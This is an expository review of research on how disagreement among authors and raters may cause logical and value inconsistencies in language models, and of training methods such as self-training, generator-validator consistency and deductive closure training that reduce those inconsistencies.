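No step in the procedure checks whether the sentences are true or consistent with one another, so any gain in consistency is a by-product. Pres and colleagues, by contrast, include a consistency function in their general objective. The procedure also has no separate teacher. In much earlier work on self-training, one model labels the data and another learns from them, whereas here the training texts change as the model's beliefs change.

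Violations fell sharply. Among models from more diverse societies with 15 authors and limited reach, the rate dropped from roughly 15% to less than 4%, and the remaining violations were smaller on average. Models improved most where the authors disagreed most, where the authors left conclusions unstated, and where the model began with many contradictions. With 25 authors, models from more diverse societies even ended with fewer violations than models from less diverse ones.

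For comparison, Betz and Richardson ran the same loop with texts from the original corpus in place of the model's own. This produced no comparable improvement, so additional training on gap-filling cannot explain the result. However, the self-written texts also come from a single model rather than from authors who disagree, and they have passed a filter for high probability. The comparison therefore does not show whether the improvement comes from the deductions in those texts or whether a model simply becomes more uniform by training on its own most probable output.

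### Confidence and convergence

Betz and Richardson used a measure called informativeness to check whether the models' degrees of belief were merely moving towards 0.5. Informativeness is the average of (1 − 2*x*)² over a model's degrees of belief *x*. A belief of 0.5 contributes 0, a belief of two thirds contributes 0.11, and a belief of 0.9 contributes 0.64.

Most models began with beliefs more informative than the vote ratios, which Betz and Richardson call overconfidence. Only models from societies with many strongly disagreeing authors began underconfident. Some of the overconfidence may come from how the votes were counted. Authors with limited reach were silent on many comparisons, and each silence pulls the vote ratio towards 0.5. A model that correctly inferred the unstated conclusions would look overconfident by this standard.

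Self-training caused the informativeness of overconfident models to drop steeply, usually below that of the votes, and then recover slowly. Hedging could therefore explain some of the early fall in violations. The later gains are harder to explain by hedging, because the models became more consistent and more informative at the same time.

Some of the models ended with more informative beliefs than the votes. Betz and Richardson suggest that this is not necessarily an error, since a model that has worked through its beliefs may be entitled to more confidence than a tally of opinions. Their argument is reasonable when a conclusion follows from what the authors agree on, but much less convincing when the authors are split two to one, because a model that has become certain no longer shows that anyone disagreed.

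The models' beliefs changed most at the start and less over time. Their distance from the starting point also seemed to level off, so Betz and Richardson conclude that each model converged to a new set of beliefs. The models that gained the most consistency moved furthest from their initial beliefs, which had roughly followed the authors' votes.

### The proposed mechanism

Betz and Richardson think that a model improves by writing down consequences to which it still gives a low probability. The model from the earlier example gives 0.9 to "*a* is taller than *b*" and to "*b* is taller than *c*", but only 0.2 to "*a* is taller than *c*". When a prompt contains the first two sentences, the model tends to continue with the third, because its training texts often continued such pairs that way. The next round of training then treats the third sentence as correct and raises its probability. When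 that probability reaches 0.6, the violation has fallen from 0.7 to 0.3, and at 0.9 there is no violation.

The self-written texts fit this account. Most of their sentences had no logical connection to what came before, but sentences that followed from earlier ones far outnumbered sentences that contradicted them. When tested separately on sentences from their own texts, the models sometimes gave them low probability. The probability they gave to the most doubtful of these sentences rose during training, so they had less to revise with each new batch of text. The account also explains how models from diverse societies could do so well. Disagreement among authors makes it hard to learn who is taller than whom, but the model can still learn to reason because every author argues by the same rules.

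The mechanism resolves disagreements by putting strong beliefs in the prompts as premises and revising weak beliefs to fit the conclusions. When the authors nearly agree on the premises, this is much like ordinary inference. In a perfect three-way cycle, however, all three beliefs are equally strong, so the outcome depends on which two the model happens to start from. The same is true of a group that settles its questions one at a time. The averaged results do not show whether the four runs of a model ended with the same ranking.

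### Reflective equilibrium as a training procedure

Betz and Richardson modelled the loop on reflective equilibrium, an idea from the philosophers Nelson Goodman and John Rawls. Reflective equilibrium is the state people reach by adjusting their particular judgments and general principles until they fit together. For example, someone may believe that a promise always binds and yet approve of breaking a lunch appointment to help an injured stranger. That person has to change either the principle or the judgment, and neither automatically takes priority.

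Philosophers disagree on the details of the method, so Betz and Richardson use a deliberately minimal version. Each revision begins with a critical look at a small part of one's beliefs and makes that part fit together better. Over time, the beliefs as a whole should become more coherent and stabilize. In the experiment, the texts written from a few prompts serve as the critical look, and training on them is the revision. The fall in violations corresponds to greater coherence, and the convergence corresponds to stabilization.

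Betz and Richardson's loop differs from the best-known formal theories of changing one's mind. Bayesian updating and the AGM theory of belief revision both assume that beliefs are initially consistent and change in response to new information. A newly pretrained model is not consistent, and the loop gives it no new information. *VAL-Bench* (2025), a test of whether models hold consistent values, considers applying AGM to language models. Disagreement in pretraining data could indicate how firmly a model should hold each belief, but no available method can detect directly from a network's internal representations whether beliefs contradict or follow from one another. Betz and Richardson's loop doesn't need such a method, because the model writes out the consequences of its beliefs.

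The thin version leaves out half of the original idea. The artificial language has no general statements, so the models have no principles to revise. They adjust particular judgments to fit one another, under fixed rules of inference that the language cannot express. The experiment therefore demonstrates something closer to making judgments cohere than to weighing them against principles. Whether either kind of coherence justifies a belief has long been disputed.

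*Self-CTRL* is closer to the original in this respect. It had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, generate a rule for handling a category of requests, then compared the rule with the model's replies. Training could then change the rule, the replies, or both at once with a chosen weight. When the rules changed, a second model that used them to predict refusals improved from 36% to 92%. When the replies changed, Llama's failure rate on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, fell from 15.0% to 0.5%. These experiments use ordinary English but do not examine whether the original mismatch was related to disagreement among authors.

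### Degrees of belief and new evidence

Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, tested similar models more strictly. They built 60 new corpora in the same language, each from 15 authors who agreed on the order of between 5% and 75% of the players. They also measured conditional beliefs, by placing other sentences before the one with the gap. Self-training lasted 300 steps and mixed in four sentences from the original corpus for every ten the model had written. Like the ordinary training term in the general objective, the corpus sentences tie the model to the authors' texts.

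One of the new tests comes from the multiplication rule for probabilities, which requires that

$$P(A\mid B)\,P(B)=P(B\mid A)\,P(A).$$

The probability that two statements, A and B, are both true should be the same whichever statement comes first. Suppose a model gives B a probability of 0.5, and A a probability of 0.8 when B comes before it. The product is 0.40. If the model also gives A a probability of 0.6, and B a probability of 0.9 when A comes before it, the product is 0.54, so the model's degrees of belief cannot be probabilities of the same two events. Pretrained models did poorly on this rule and were also too sensitive to the order of the preceding sentences. Self-training could reduce both faults substantially. The models already met the requirement that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1.

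The transitivity test also changed in 2023, requiring a conclusion to be at least as probable as the product of its two premises. If each premise has a probability of 0.9, the conclusion needs at least 0.81. For three equally probable beliefs that form a cycle, the 2022 test counts a violation when each belief's probability is above 0.5, and the 2023 test when it is above about 0.62, but the beliefs are probabilistically incoherent only above two thirds. The violation rates of the two studies are therefore not directly comparable, but both fell during self-training.

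Self-training did not improve one important score, the model's belief in an argument's conclusion when it is given the premises. This belief should be close to 1, but often it was not. Betz and Richardson found that the failures were concentrated on conclusions that the model had strongly disbelieved beforehand. The premises nearly always raised the belief, and for other conclusions they raised it almost to 1. Betz and Richardson regard this as good alignment on the whole, but strongly disbelieved conclusions are the ones that the proposed mechanism most needs to correct.

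The second half of the study tested whether a model could accept a new fact and revise its other beliefs accordingly. The new fact was a single sentence that contradicted something all the authors had agreed on. Betz and Richardson continued the self-training loop and inserted the sentence into a fifth of the prompts, next to two strong beliefs. The models came to accept the new fact fully. Their scores on the rules of probability did not get significantly worse, although the models trained on authors with unlimited reach violated transitivity somewhat more often than before.

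After learning a new fact, an ideal Bayesian would set its belief in every other statement to its earlier conditional belief given that fact. The models' beliefs moved toward these values but did not reach them, partly because the conditional beliefs themselves shifted. Betz and Richardson call the models "at most, noisy Bayesian agents". Runs under nearly the same conditions sometimes went very differently, and the researchers could not say why.

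Betz and Richardson also tried to teach the new fact without self-training. In one version, the model trained on the new sentence together with a fixed record of its earlier beliefs. It lost nearly all of its information, and its transitivity scores became more than four times worse. In the other version, it trained on the new sentence alone, and its consistency also worsened dramatically. Both are fairly weak comparisons. A fixed record keeps training the model on beliefs that the new fact has made untenable, and a model that sees only one sentence can fit it by giving the same letter everywhere. The results show that a model needs fresh, related text to absorb a new fact, but text from other sources might work as well. Betz and Richardson propose replacing the self-written texts with texts generated by explicit rules, which would help to show whether the model has to write the texts itself.

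### From rankings to natural language

The 2022 paper describes the new beliefs as "epistemically superior", but the experiment can only show that they are more consistent. The simulated authors rank the players largely at random and there is no true order, so no ranking is more accurate than another. Betz and Richardson point out that a true order would be easy to add and would show whether self-training brings a model closer to the facts or only makes its errors consistent with each other.

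The artificial corpus is also unusually favourable to the remedy. Every author is honest, consistent and equally productive, and argues validly. A model that imitates them will mostly write valid arguments, so its own texts are fairly safe to train on. People on the web also write bad arguments and change the meaning of a word halfway through. A model that had learned those habits could draw false conclusions from its beliefs, and training on its own texts would reinforce them.

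In the 2022 paper, Betz and Richardson also leave open whether models such as GPT-3 could improve in the same way. They are less cautious about the cause of such models' contradictions. DebateLab@KIT's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?*, a plain-language summary of both studies, states that discursive dilemmas can explain the inconsistencies in a large language model's beliefs. The experiments support this explanation only for small models that have learned nothing but rankings.

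Later work has taken up parts of the idea in natural language. *Language Models with Rationality* (2023) wraps a question-answering model in a layer that finds and resolves contradictions among its answers. The model stays frozen, so this does not test self-training. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) connects reflective equilibrium to a procedure that repeatedly resamples one of a model's answers with other current answers in context. In a test with a one-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 24.86% to 35.58% after 40 rounds on the problems used in the procedure, and from roughly 30% to 40% on separate problems.

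Unlike the rankings, these problems have correct answers, so the experiment shows that coherence and accuracy can increase together. The experiment does not concern disagreement, and the procedure changes only the examples in the model's prompt, not its parameters. In preliminary runs, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow set that was coherent but often wrong. Qiu and colleagues reduced this by drawing half of the new answers from the model's original prompt.

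A limited search found no study using natural language that begins with known disagreement among authors, measures the contradictions of a model trained on their texts, and then tests how self-training affects those contradictions. Betz and Richardson suggest starting with models trained from scratch on a small, well-defined part of English, such as causal reasoning about a limited physical setting, where researchers could still control what the authors believe.

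## Disagreement in human datasets and inconsistency in released models

In a simulated society, researchers know what every author believes. For ordinary language models, they have had to measure separately how often the people who supply training data disagree and how often the finished models contradict themselves.

### How often raters disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual ratings behind two datasets used to train reward models. In MultiPref, four people compared the two responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response in about 12,000 pairs. Raters preferred opposite responses in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one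 rater who significantly preferred it.

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. In a version that penalises large disagreements more heavily, kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.890 for a newer dataset of 40,476 samples, which suggests that its raters hardly disagree.

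Stricter recruitment and quality control explain part of that high figure, but so does the way the researchers processed the ratings. For each sample, they kept only the three ratings that agreed most, and they dropped the sample if those three were more than two points apart. This raises agreement even when raters choose at random. If five people each toss a coin to choose between two responses, at least three always match, so keeping the closest three would give perfect agreement. The real scale had six steps, so the effect is weaker. HelpSteer2-Preference, a related dataset that went through the same filters, has a kappa of 0.878, against 0.389 for the unfiltered HelpSteer2 ratings. Filtering may not account for the whole gap, because raters compared responses directly in HelpSteer2-Preference and scored them separately in HelpSteer2.

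Using language models as raters also makes labels more uniform, though not necessarily more accurate. *TaP* (2025), which describes a way to generate preference data automatically, reports that human raters agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples, while language models agreed with one another on more than 90%.

A limited search found no comparable rate for the people who write demonstrations. The rate can't be calculated if each request has only one writer. A demonstration also might not express its writer's opinion. For *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL* (2025), writers produced neutral answers to contested questions, as well as blatantly one-sided answers to serve as bad examples. They alternated between one-sided answers they agreed with and ones they disagreed with.

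### Why raters disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also read samples of the disputed pairs to find out why the raters disagreed. The table gives the more common causes. Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
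| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| An error in a response | 14% | 24% |

The categories involve some judgment, since three of the researchers who classified the same pairs agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). Even so, most of the disagreements in the data concern style. Training on them might make a model inconsistent about when to use bullet points, but not about euthanasia. The figures for general-purpose datasets are therefore weak evidence of how much conflict over values a model absorbs.

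Careless rating is easier to recognise when the same person rates the same thing twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which someone gave an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed only four to confusion about the task, such as a score of 47 and then 1 for a response that merely repeated the prompt. In 25 cases, they judged that the rater had no real opinion because the exchange was a greeting or similarly empty. In 14, the rater seemed to have formed a judgment on the spot. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive. Only one case seemed to reflect a real but unsettled view. The researchers inferred these causes from the content of the exchanges, so the proportions are rough.

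This instability affects the aggregate ratings. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest on a 100-point scale. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Weighting raters by their estimated reliability, as Huang, Zong and colleagues do in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, could therefore change which values a model learns as well as reduce noise.

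People also read instructions differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that asking a rater the same question again cannot detect this, because each rater may apply their own definition with perfect consistency. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, distinguish datasets that prescribe a definition from those that leave it to the raters. Disagreement is an error in the first kind and part of the data in the second. To reduce noise in the labels, OpenAI gave detailed instructions to the raters for WebGPT, a question-answering model. Anthropic mostly let its raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

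A shared definition can produce close agreement even on contested topics. In the study of neutral answers, 14 raters read Wikipedia's definition of a neutral point of view before scoring answers from 0 to 5. About 75% of the scores were within half a point of that answer's average. Each average included the rater's own score, which makes the agreement look somewhat closer than it was.

However, shared training does not remove every difference. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts disagreed about the safety of mental-health responses. The paper attributes this to their different clinical philosophies and argues that averaging cannot resolve such differences. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 members of the public in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between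 model-generated responses selected to represent opposing values, such as traditional and secular ones. Every country had substantial numbers of people on each side.

Frequent disagreement does not always produce the majority cycles described earlier. *TASTE* (2026) reports on groups of five designers who judged AI-generated graphic designs. In each group, one designer disagreed with the others on nearly everything, yet preference cycles were no more common than in the study's chance baseline. The paper suggests that cycles would require organised factions. An agreement rate alone therefore cannot show whether majority answers contradict one another.

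### How consistent released models are

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) report the most favourable results in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* They used GPT-4 to generate about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They compared each model's answers across paraphrases, related questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and translations. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were relatively consistent on all four. On paraphrases and related questions, the two tests that people also took, these models were about as consistent as people or more so.

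The measure of inconsistency runs from 0 to about 0.46 for yes-or-no questions. Across related questions, it averaged 0.29 for 84 human participants, 0.19 for the chat version of Llama 3 70B and 0.12 for its pretrained version. The chat model's inconsistency varied by topic, from about 0.4 on euthanasia to 0 on women's rights. The model was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones, while GPT-4o was only about 17% more consistent. Open-ended answers were usually somewhat less consistent than multiple-choice ones.

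The comparison overstates the models' consistency relative to people's. A person gives one answer to each question, whereas Moore and colleagues recorded the probability that a model assigned to each option. A person who says yes to one paraphrase and no to another gets the full 0.46. A model whose probability of yes falls from 60% to 40% has also reversed its most likely answer, but it scores less than a sixth of that. Pretrained models may look especially consistent for the same reason, if they spread their probabilities more evenly than chat models do.

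*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion. The researchers gave five leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions from international surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between different countries' average answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another test, the models rated job application letters that expressed opposite cultural values. Their preferences shifted when they had to explain their reasoning first, and when the rating scale had four or six points instead of five.

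More recently, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models ten questions from an international values survey. They put each question under 30 different system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and also repeated it ten times under one of them. They then compared the variation within each model with the spread between the models' average answers:

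$$\mathrm{NSR}=\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

Here σ<sub>seed</sub> is the standard deviation of one model's answers when only chance varies, σ<sub>prompt</sub> is the standard deviation of its answers across the 30 prompts, and σ<sub>culture</sub> is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of the 117 usable combinations of model and question. It exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o, but on only two for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. When asked how justifiable homosexuality is, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different number from its reference answer under 25 of 29 alternative prompts, although the standard deviation of its answers was only 1.23 on a ten-point scale.

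This ratio measures how well a survey can distinguish models, not how steady each model is. If all the models had nearly the same average, even slight variation within one of them would push the ratio above 1.

### Why the studies disagree

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) claim in *Utility Engineering* that models form more coherent value systems as they become more capable. Their evidence is that the choices of more capable models fit a utility function more closely. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. They asked models to choose between outcomes, such as saving some number of lives in one country or in another, and reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others.

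Khan and colleagues repeated a version of this test with GPT-4o and 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model again favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" in every comparison. This result is compatible with the claim of coherence, because valuing all lives equally also fits a utility function. But it shows that the same model can express two coherent sets of preferences that contradict each other. Coherence in one format is therefore weak evidence that a model has stable values.

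The other studies also hold different things fixed, as the table shows.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | Paraphrase, related question, format, language | Large models are relatively consistent, at about the human level where people took the same test |
| Mazeika and colleagues | The outcomes compared, within a forced choice | Choices fit a utility function better as models become more capable |
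| Khan and colleagues | Order and form of the options, rating scale, role | Shifts are often larger than the differences between countries |
| Nguyen and Ahmad | Tone, description of the respondent, random seed | Variation within a model exceeds the spread between models in 42% of cases |

The studies also use different baselines to judge the size of a shift. Moore and colleagues compare models with individual people, who are quite inconsistent. Khan and colleagues compare models' shifts with differences between national averages, which are small because averaging cancels out most of the variation between individuals. A model could be steadier than a typical person and still shift by more than the gap between two countries. All four results could be true of one model. Nearly all the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates may not hold for newer ones.

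### Models that infer an author

Some changes of framing may alter a model's answers because they suggest a different author. To predict how a page continues, it helps to work out who is writing. A page that opens with a prayer and a page that opens with a party manifesto are likely to continue with different opinions on divorce. Jacob Andreas argued in 2022 that a language model can infer from a text what sort of author probably wrote it, and continue accordingly. A new framing could then call up another author's views. In symbols, the probability of answer *y* to question *q* with framing *z* is

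$$p(y\mid q,z)=\sum_{k}p(k\mid q,z)\,p(y\mid q,k),$$

where *k* runs over the kinds of author in the training text. The first factor is how likely the model considers each kind of author, given the question and its framing, and the second is how such an author would answer. Vote-ratio averaging is the special case in which the first factor always equals each author's share of the text.

The predictions differ for the three authors who rank items a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. With no other information, each author has a weight of one third, and "a above b", "b above c" and "c above a" each have a probability of two thirds. If the prompt begins with "a above b", this rules out the second author, and the probabilities of the other two statements fall to one half. If the prompt also contains "b above c", only the first author fits, and the model should reject "c above a", whereas with fixed weights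 the probability of that statement would stay at two thirds.

A model that infers its author can therefore contradict itself between conversations while becoming more consistent within each. A model that had only learned to reason would also reject "c above a" after reading the two premises. A sharper test would be to ask the model about a different pair of items on which the first author has an unusual view.

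Betz and Richardson's results do not distinguish between the two accounts. Their main test gave the model a single sentence with nothing to identify its author, and both accounts predict the vote share in that case.

The best experimental support for this account is indirect. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, found that pretrained models adapt to varied human judgments better than models trained to follow instructions. The account predicts this because pretraining rewards a model for working out who is writing, while later training teaches it to answer as one assistant. However, adapting to examples does not prove that a model represents an author, because the model could simply be copying a pattern in the answers.

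Zhang, Milli and colleagues provide evidence that models can still express views that rarely appear in their default responses. They tested 21 models on everyday requests in English, and nearly all the responses leaned toward secular values and self-expression. When they sampled four responses to each request in the usual way, on average 15% of the sets included a response with traditional values. This rose to 60% when they asked a model to write four responses that "represent diverse values". In Hindi, some models gave more traditional answers without such a request. This fits a model inferring an author, but it also fits a model averaging over the people who write in Hindi.

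Attempts to make models express a particular group's views have often failed. Khan and colleagues asked models to answer as people from 15 countries would. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from real people's answers as the countries' answers were from one another. With prompts optimised by software, the ratio was 1.94. Moore and colleagues added the name of a value, such as "universalism", to questions about that value. Adding the names of unrelated values changed the answers more. These failures are evidence against the simplest version of the account, but a label may not identify an author well. Moore and colleagues cite earlier work in which a person's previous survey answers predicted later ones better than any group label did.

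The account also changes how to read some of the evidence of instability. When Khan and colleagues told a model to rate application letters as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, its preferences shifted significantly on three of six cultural dimensions. They regard these roles as trivial variations. If models infer an author, however, we should expect some shift, because managers and applicants write different things about job applications. Reversing a list of answer options also produced large shifts, although the order reveals almost nothing about an author's opinions. Neither account explains these shifts, which look like sensitivity to format.

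### What observation cannot separate

Chat models, like people, are less consistent on controversial topics. This is the strongest hint that disagreement between authors matters, but other explanations fit equally well. A model may be close to evenly split on such topics, for whatever reason, so that any rewording changes its answer. Questions about euthanasia may also differ more from one another than questions about women's rights, since someone can accept euthanasia morally but oppose making it legal. The pattern is also weaker in pretrained models, where disagreement between authors should have the most direct effect.

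Researchers cannot simply subtract sampling noise either, because the noise may reflect disagreement among the human authors. If a model exactly reproduces a two-to-one split among them, two samples of its answer to the same question will differ 2 × ⅔ × ⅓ = 4/9 of the time. Nguyen and Ahmad's method would count all of this as chance variation. Setting the model to always choose its most likely answer would remove the noise but hide the disagreement.

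The third part of their calculation, the spread between models, doesn't identify authors either. The three Chinese Qwen2.5 models all fell on the self-expressive side of the cultural map. AceGPT, a model trained further on Arabic text, refused to answer the question about national pride and so couldn't be placed on the map. Nguyen and Ahmad conclude that training data alone poorly explains why most models lean Western. But they asked every question in English, and a model that infers a text's author might answer an English question as an English-speaking author would, whatever else was in its training data.

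According to *Hidden Consensus* (2026), Ali and colleagues showed that the demographic mix of raters and how their disagreements are handled can change what a model learns. This does not show where contradictions come from, because a model's behaviour can change without becoming more or less consistent.

To separate the causes, researchers could train several models on each of three collections of natural-language text, matched for topic, length and variety of wording. In the first collection, all the authors would agree. In the second, their majority views would form cycles, and in the third, they would split into two internally consistent camps. The researchers would then ask every model the same questions many times, in identical wording, in neutral rewordings, and after a passage in the voice of one of the authors.

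Models trained on agreeing authors could contradict themselves only because of sensitivity to wording, sampling noise or other faults, so any increase in contradictions in the other two groups would measure the effect of disagreement. If models average the authors' votes and always give their most likely answer, those trained on the cycles should contradict themselves much more often than those trained on the two camps. If models infer an author, they should contradict themselves much less often after a passage in one author's voice, but if they average with fixed weights, the passage should make no difference.

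## Training related answers to agree logically

Developers can train a model to keep two answers consistent if they know how the answers should relate, even if they don't know where the model's contradictions came from. Several methods do this for logical relations, all with ordinary language models, so they test a remedy for contradictions but not the claim that disagreement among authors causes them. The methods differ in which answer the model gives up when two conflict.

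### Answers and the model's own checks

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, and "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) calls agreement between two such answers generator-validator consistency. A generator query asks the model for an answer, and a validator query asks the same model to check it.

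A model could pass this test by labeling everything it writes correct. To prevent this, Li and colleagues ask at random for either a right answer (*r* = 1) or a wrong one (*r* = −1). The model then labels its answer correct (*v* = 1) or incorrect (*v* = −1), and the pair is consistent when *v* = *r*. In some tasks, the model instead chooses the better of two texts, which appear in random order. A model that always gives the same verdict scores about 50% in both formats.

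A model's answer and its check of that answer can be inconsistent even when the check is right. One task gives the equation 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 and asks the model to change one number so that the total is 52. Changing the 4 to a 1 would work. If the model instead offers 4 × 7 + 3 × 11, which is 61, and then correctly says that the total is not 52, the two are inconsistent because the answer was wrong.

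In June 2023, GPT-4 was consistent on 76% of pairs and Alpaca-30B, an open model, on 60%. Alpaca was close to chance on four of the six tasks. Both models are out of date, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

Li and colleagues then collected pairs from Alpaca-30B, discarded the inconsistent ones, and fine-tuned the model to make the remaining answers and verdicts more probable. They used the new model to produce a fresh set of pairs, trained the original model on those, and continued for three rounds. The training used no human labels. Average consistency rose from 65.1% to 85.9% after one round and 94.1% after three, a gain of 29 percentage points. The headline figure of 60% implies a somewhat larger gain, but the base model scored higher in this comparison because it wrote out its reasoning on the two arithmetic tasks.

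Training on all the pairs, including the inconsistent ones, left consistency at 63.4%, so the filter was necessary. In Betz and Richardson's simulated societies, self-training reduced contradictions without any such filter, but those models had learned from authors who always argued validly. The gains also extended to writing styles that were not in the training data, where consistency rose from 65.9% to 87.1%.

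Li and colleagues measured accuracy separately. The table compares the base model with the model after three rounds. GPT-4 rated the answers in the last three tasks.

| Task | Consistency | Accuracy of answers | Accuracy of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 62.9% → 96.5% | 66.8% → 72.7% | 74.3% → 82.9% |
| Changing an equation | 71.2% → 97.0% | 44.1% → 47.5% | 97.0% → 96.3% |
| Factual questions | 79.9% → 96.4% | 66.3% → 67.5% | 65.4% → 69.6% |
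| Obeying the higher-priority instruction | 49.0% → 98.0% | 41.8% → 83.7% | 81.7% → 99.6% |
| Rewriting in a given style | 75.9% → 93.9% | 89.2% → 88.4% | 75.4% → 85.3% |
| Harmless replies to harmful questions | 51.6% → 82.8% | 75.4% → 83.7% | 85.7% → 96.7% |

Accuracy mostly improved, but by much less than consistency. On the equation task, accuracy rose to 63.1% in the first round of training. It fell from 62.5% to 47.5% between the second and third rounds, while consistency stayed at about 97%. A validator that was right 96.3% of the time should have rejected most of the wrong answers, which would have limited consistency to about 74%. Either the model checked its own answers less reliably than the test answers, or the tests differed in some other way.

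The method has no rule for which side gives way. When an answer and a verdict conflict, the pair simply drops out, and the model learns from cases where the two agree. This helps if agreement is evidence of being right. Suppose that the answer is right with probability *g*, the verdict is right with probability *v*, and their errors are independent. Among consistent pairs, the share in which both are right is

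$$\frac{gv}{gv+(1-g)(1-v)}.$$

On arithmetic, Alpaca-30B's answers were right 66% of the time and its verdicts 72% of the time before filtering. The formula predicts that 83% of the filtered answers would be right, which matches what Li and colleagues found. The match is partly luck, since the filtered verdicts were 91% accurate. The smaller Alpaca-7B's verdicts were right only 40.1% of the time, so the formula predicts that filtering would make its answers less accurate. Their accuracy instead rose from 39.3% to 42.7%.

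The filter is weak because a model's answers and its verdicts on them may not be independent. If a model has learned a common misconception, it will probably state it and then confirm it, and the filter will keep the pair. When the model was clearly better at either answering or judging, training mainly improved the weaker skill. On factual questions and style, the verdicts improved but the answers hardly changed. With Alpaca-7B, consistency on style rose from 60.7% to 82.2%, while the quality of the rewrites fell from 61.2% to 59.8%.

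Later methods, such as *Self-CTRL*, apply the idea to other pairs of outputs.

### Deductive closure training

Statements can also conflict when none of them says whether another is true. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) addresses such conflicts by having a model work out what follows from a statement before being trained on it. The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them. Ordinary training raises the probability of the sentences in the data but not necessarily of their consequences, including the conclusions, discussed earlier, that no author writes down.

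The procedure has four steps:

1. It starts from a seed statement, which the model may write itself or a developer may supply.
2. The model writes some statements that the seed implies and some that contradict it.
3. The model estimates how likely each statement is to be true on its own, and the procedure picks the most probable set of true-or-false labels that is logically consistent.
4. The model trains on the statements labelled true. For tests of fact-checking, it also learns to call the others false.

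A set of labels counts as consistent if a true seed makes all its implications true and all its contradictions false. A false seed places no restriction on the rest. In symbols, the procedure chooses

$$T^*=\arg\max_T\; c(T)\prod_j p(t_j\mid r_j),$$

where *t*<sub>j</sub> is the label of statement *r*<sub>j</sub>, *p* is the model's probability for that label, and *c*(*T*) is 1 for a consistent set of labels and 0 otherwise.

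One of the paper's example seeds is "Country music originated in the United Kingdom". Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to this seed, 0.3 to an implication, "Country music originated in Europe", and 0.8 to a contradiction, "Country music originated in the United States". These probabilities are invented.

| Seed (UK) | Implication (Europe) | Contradiction (US) | Probability | Consistent? |
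|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 0.144 | no |
| true | true | false | 0.036 | yes |
| true | false | true | 0.336 | no |
| true | false | false | 0.084 | no |
| false | true | true | 0.096 | yes |
| false | true | false | 0.024 | yes |
| false | false | true | 0.224 | yes |
| false | false | false | 0.056 | yes |

If the model judged each statement separately, it would accept both the UK and the US as the place of origin, a combination with a probability of 0.336. The most probable consistent set has a probability of 0.224 and rejects the UK, even though the model rated that statement more likely true than false. If a developer had marked the seed as true, the second row would be the only consistent option, and the model would have to reject the correct statement about the US.

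The rule can also miss contradictions, because the procedure checks each statement only against the seed. The table's fifth row counts as consistent even though it has country music beginning in both Europe and the United States. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that they applied the method to a single layer of implications.

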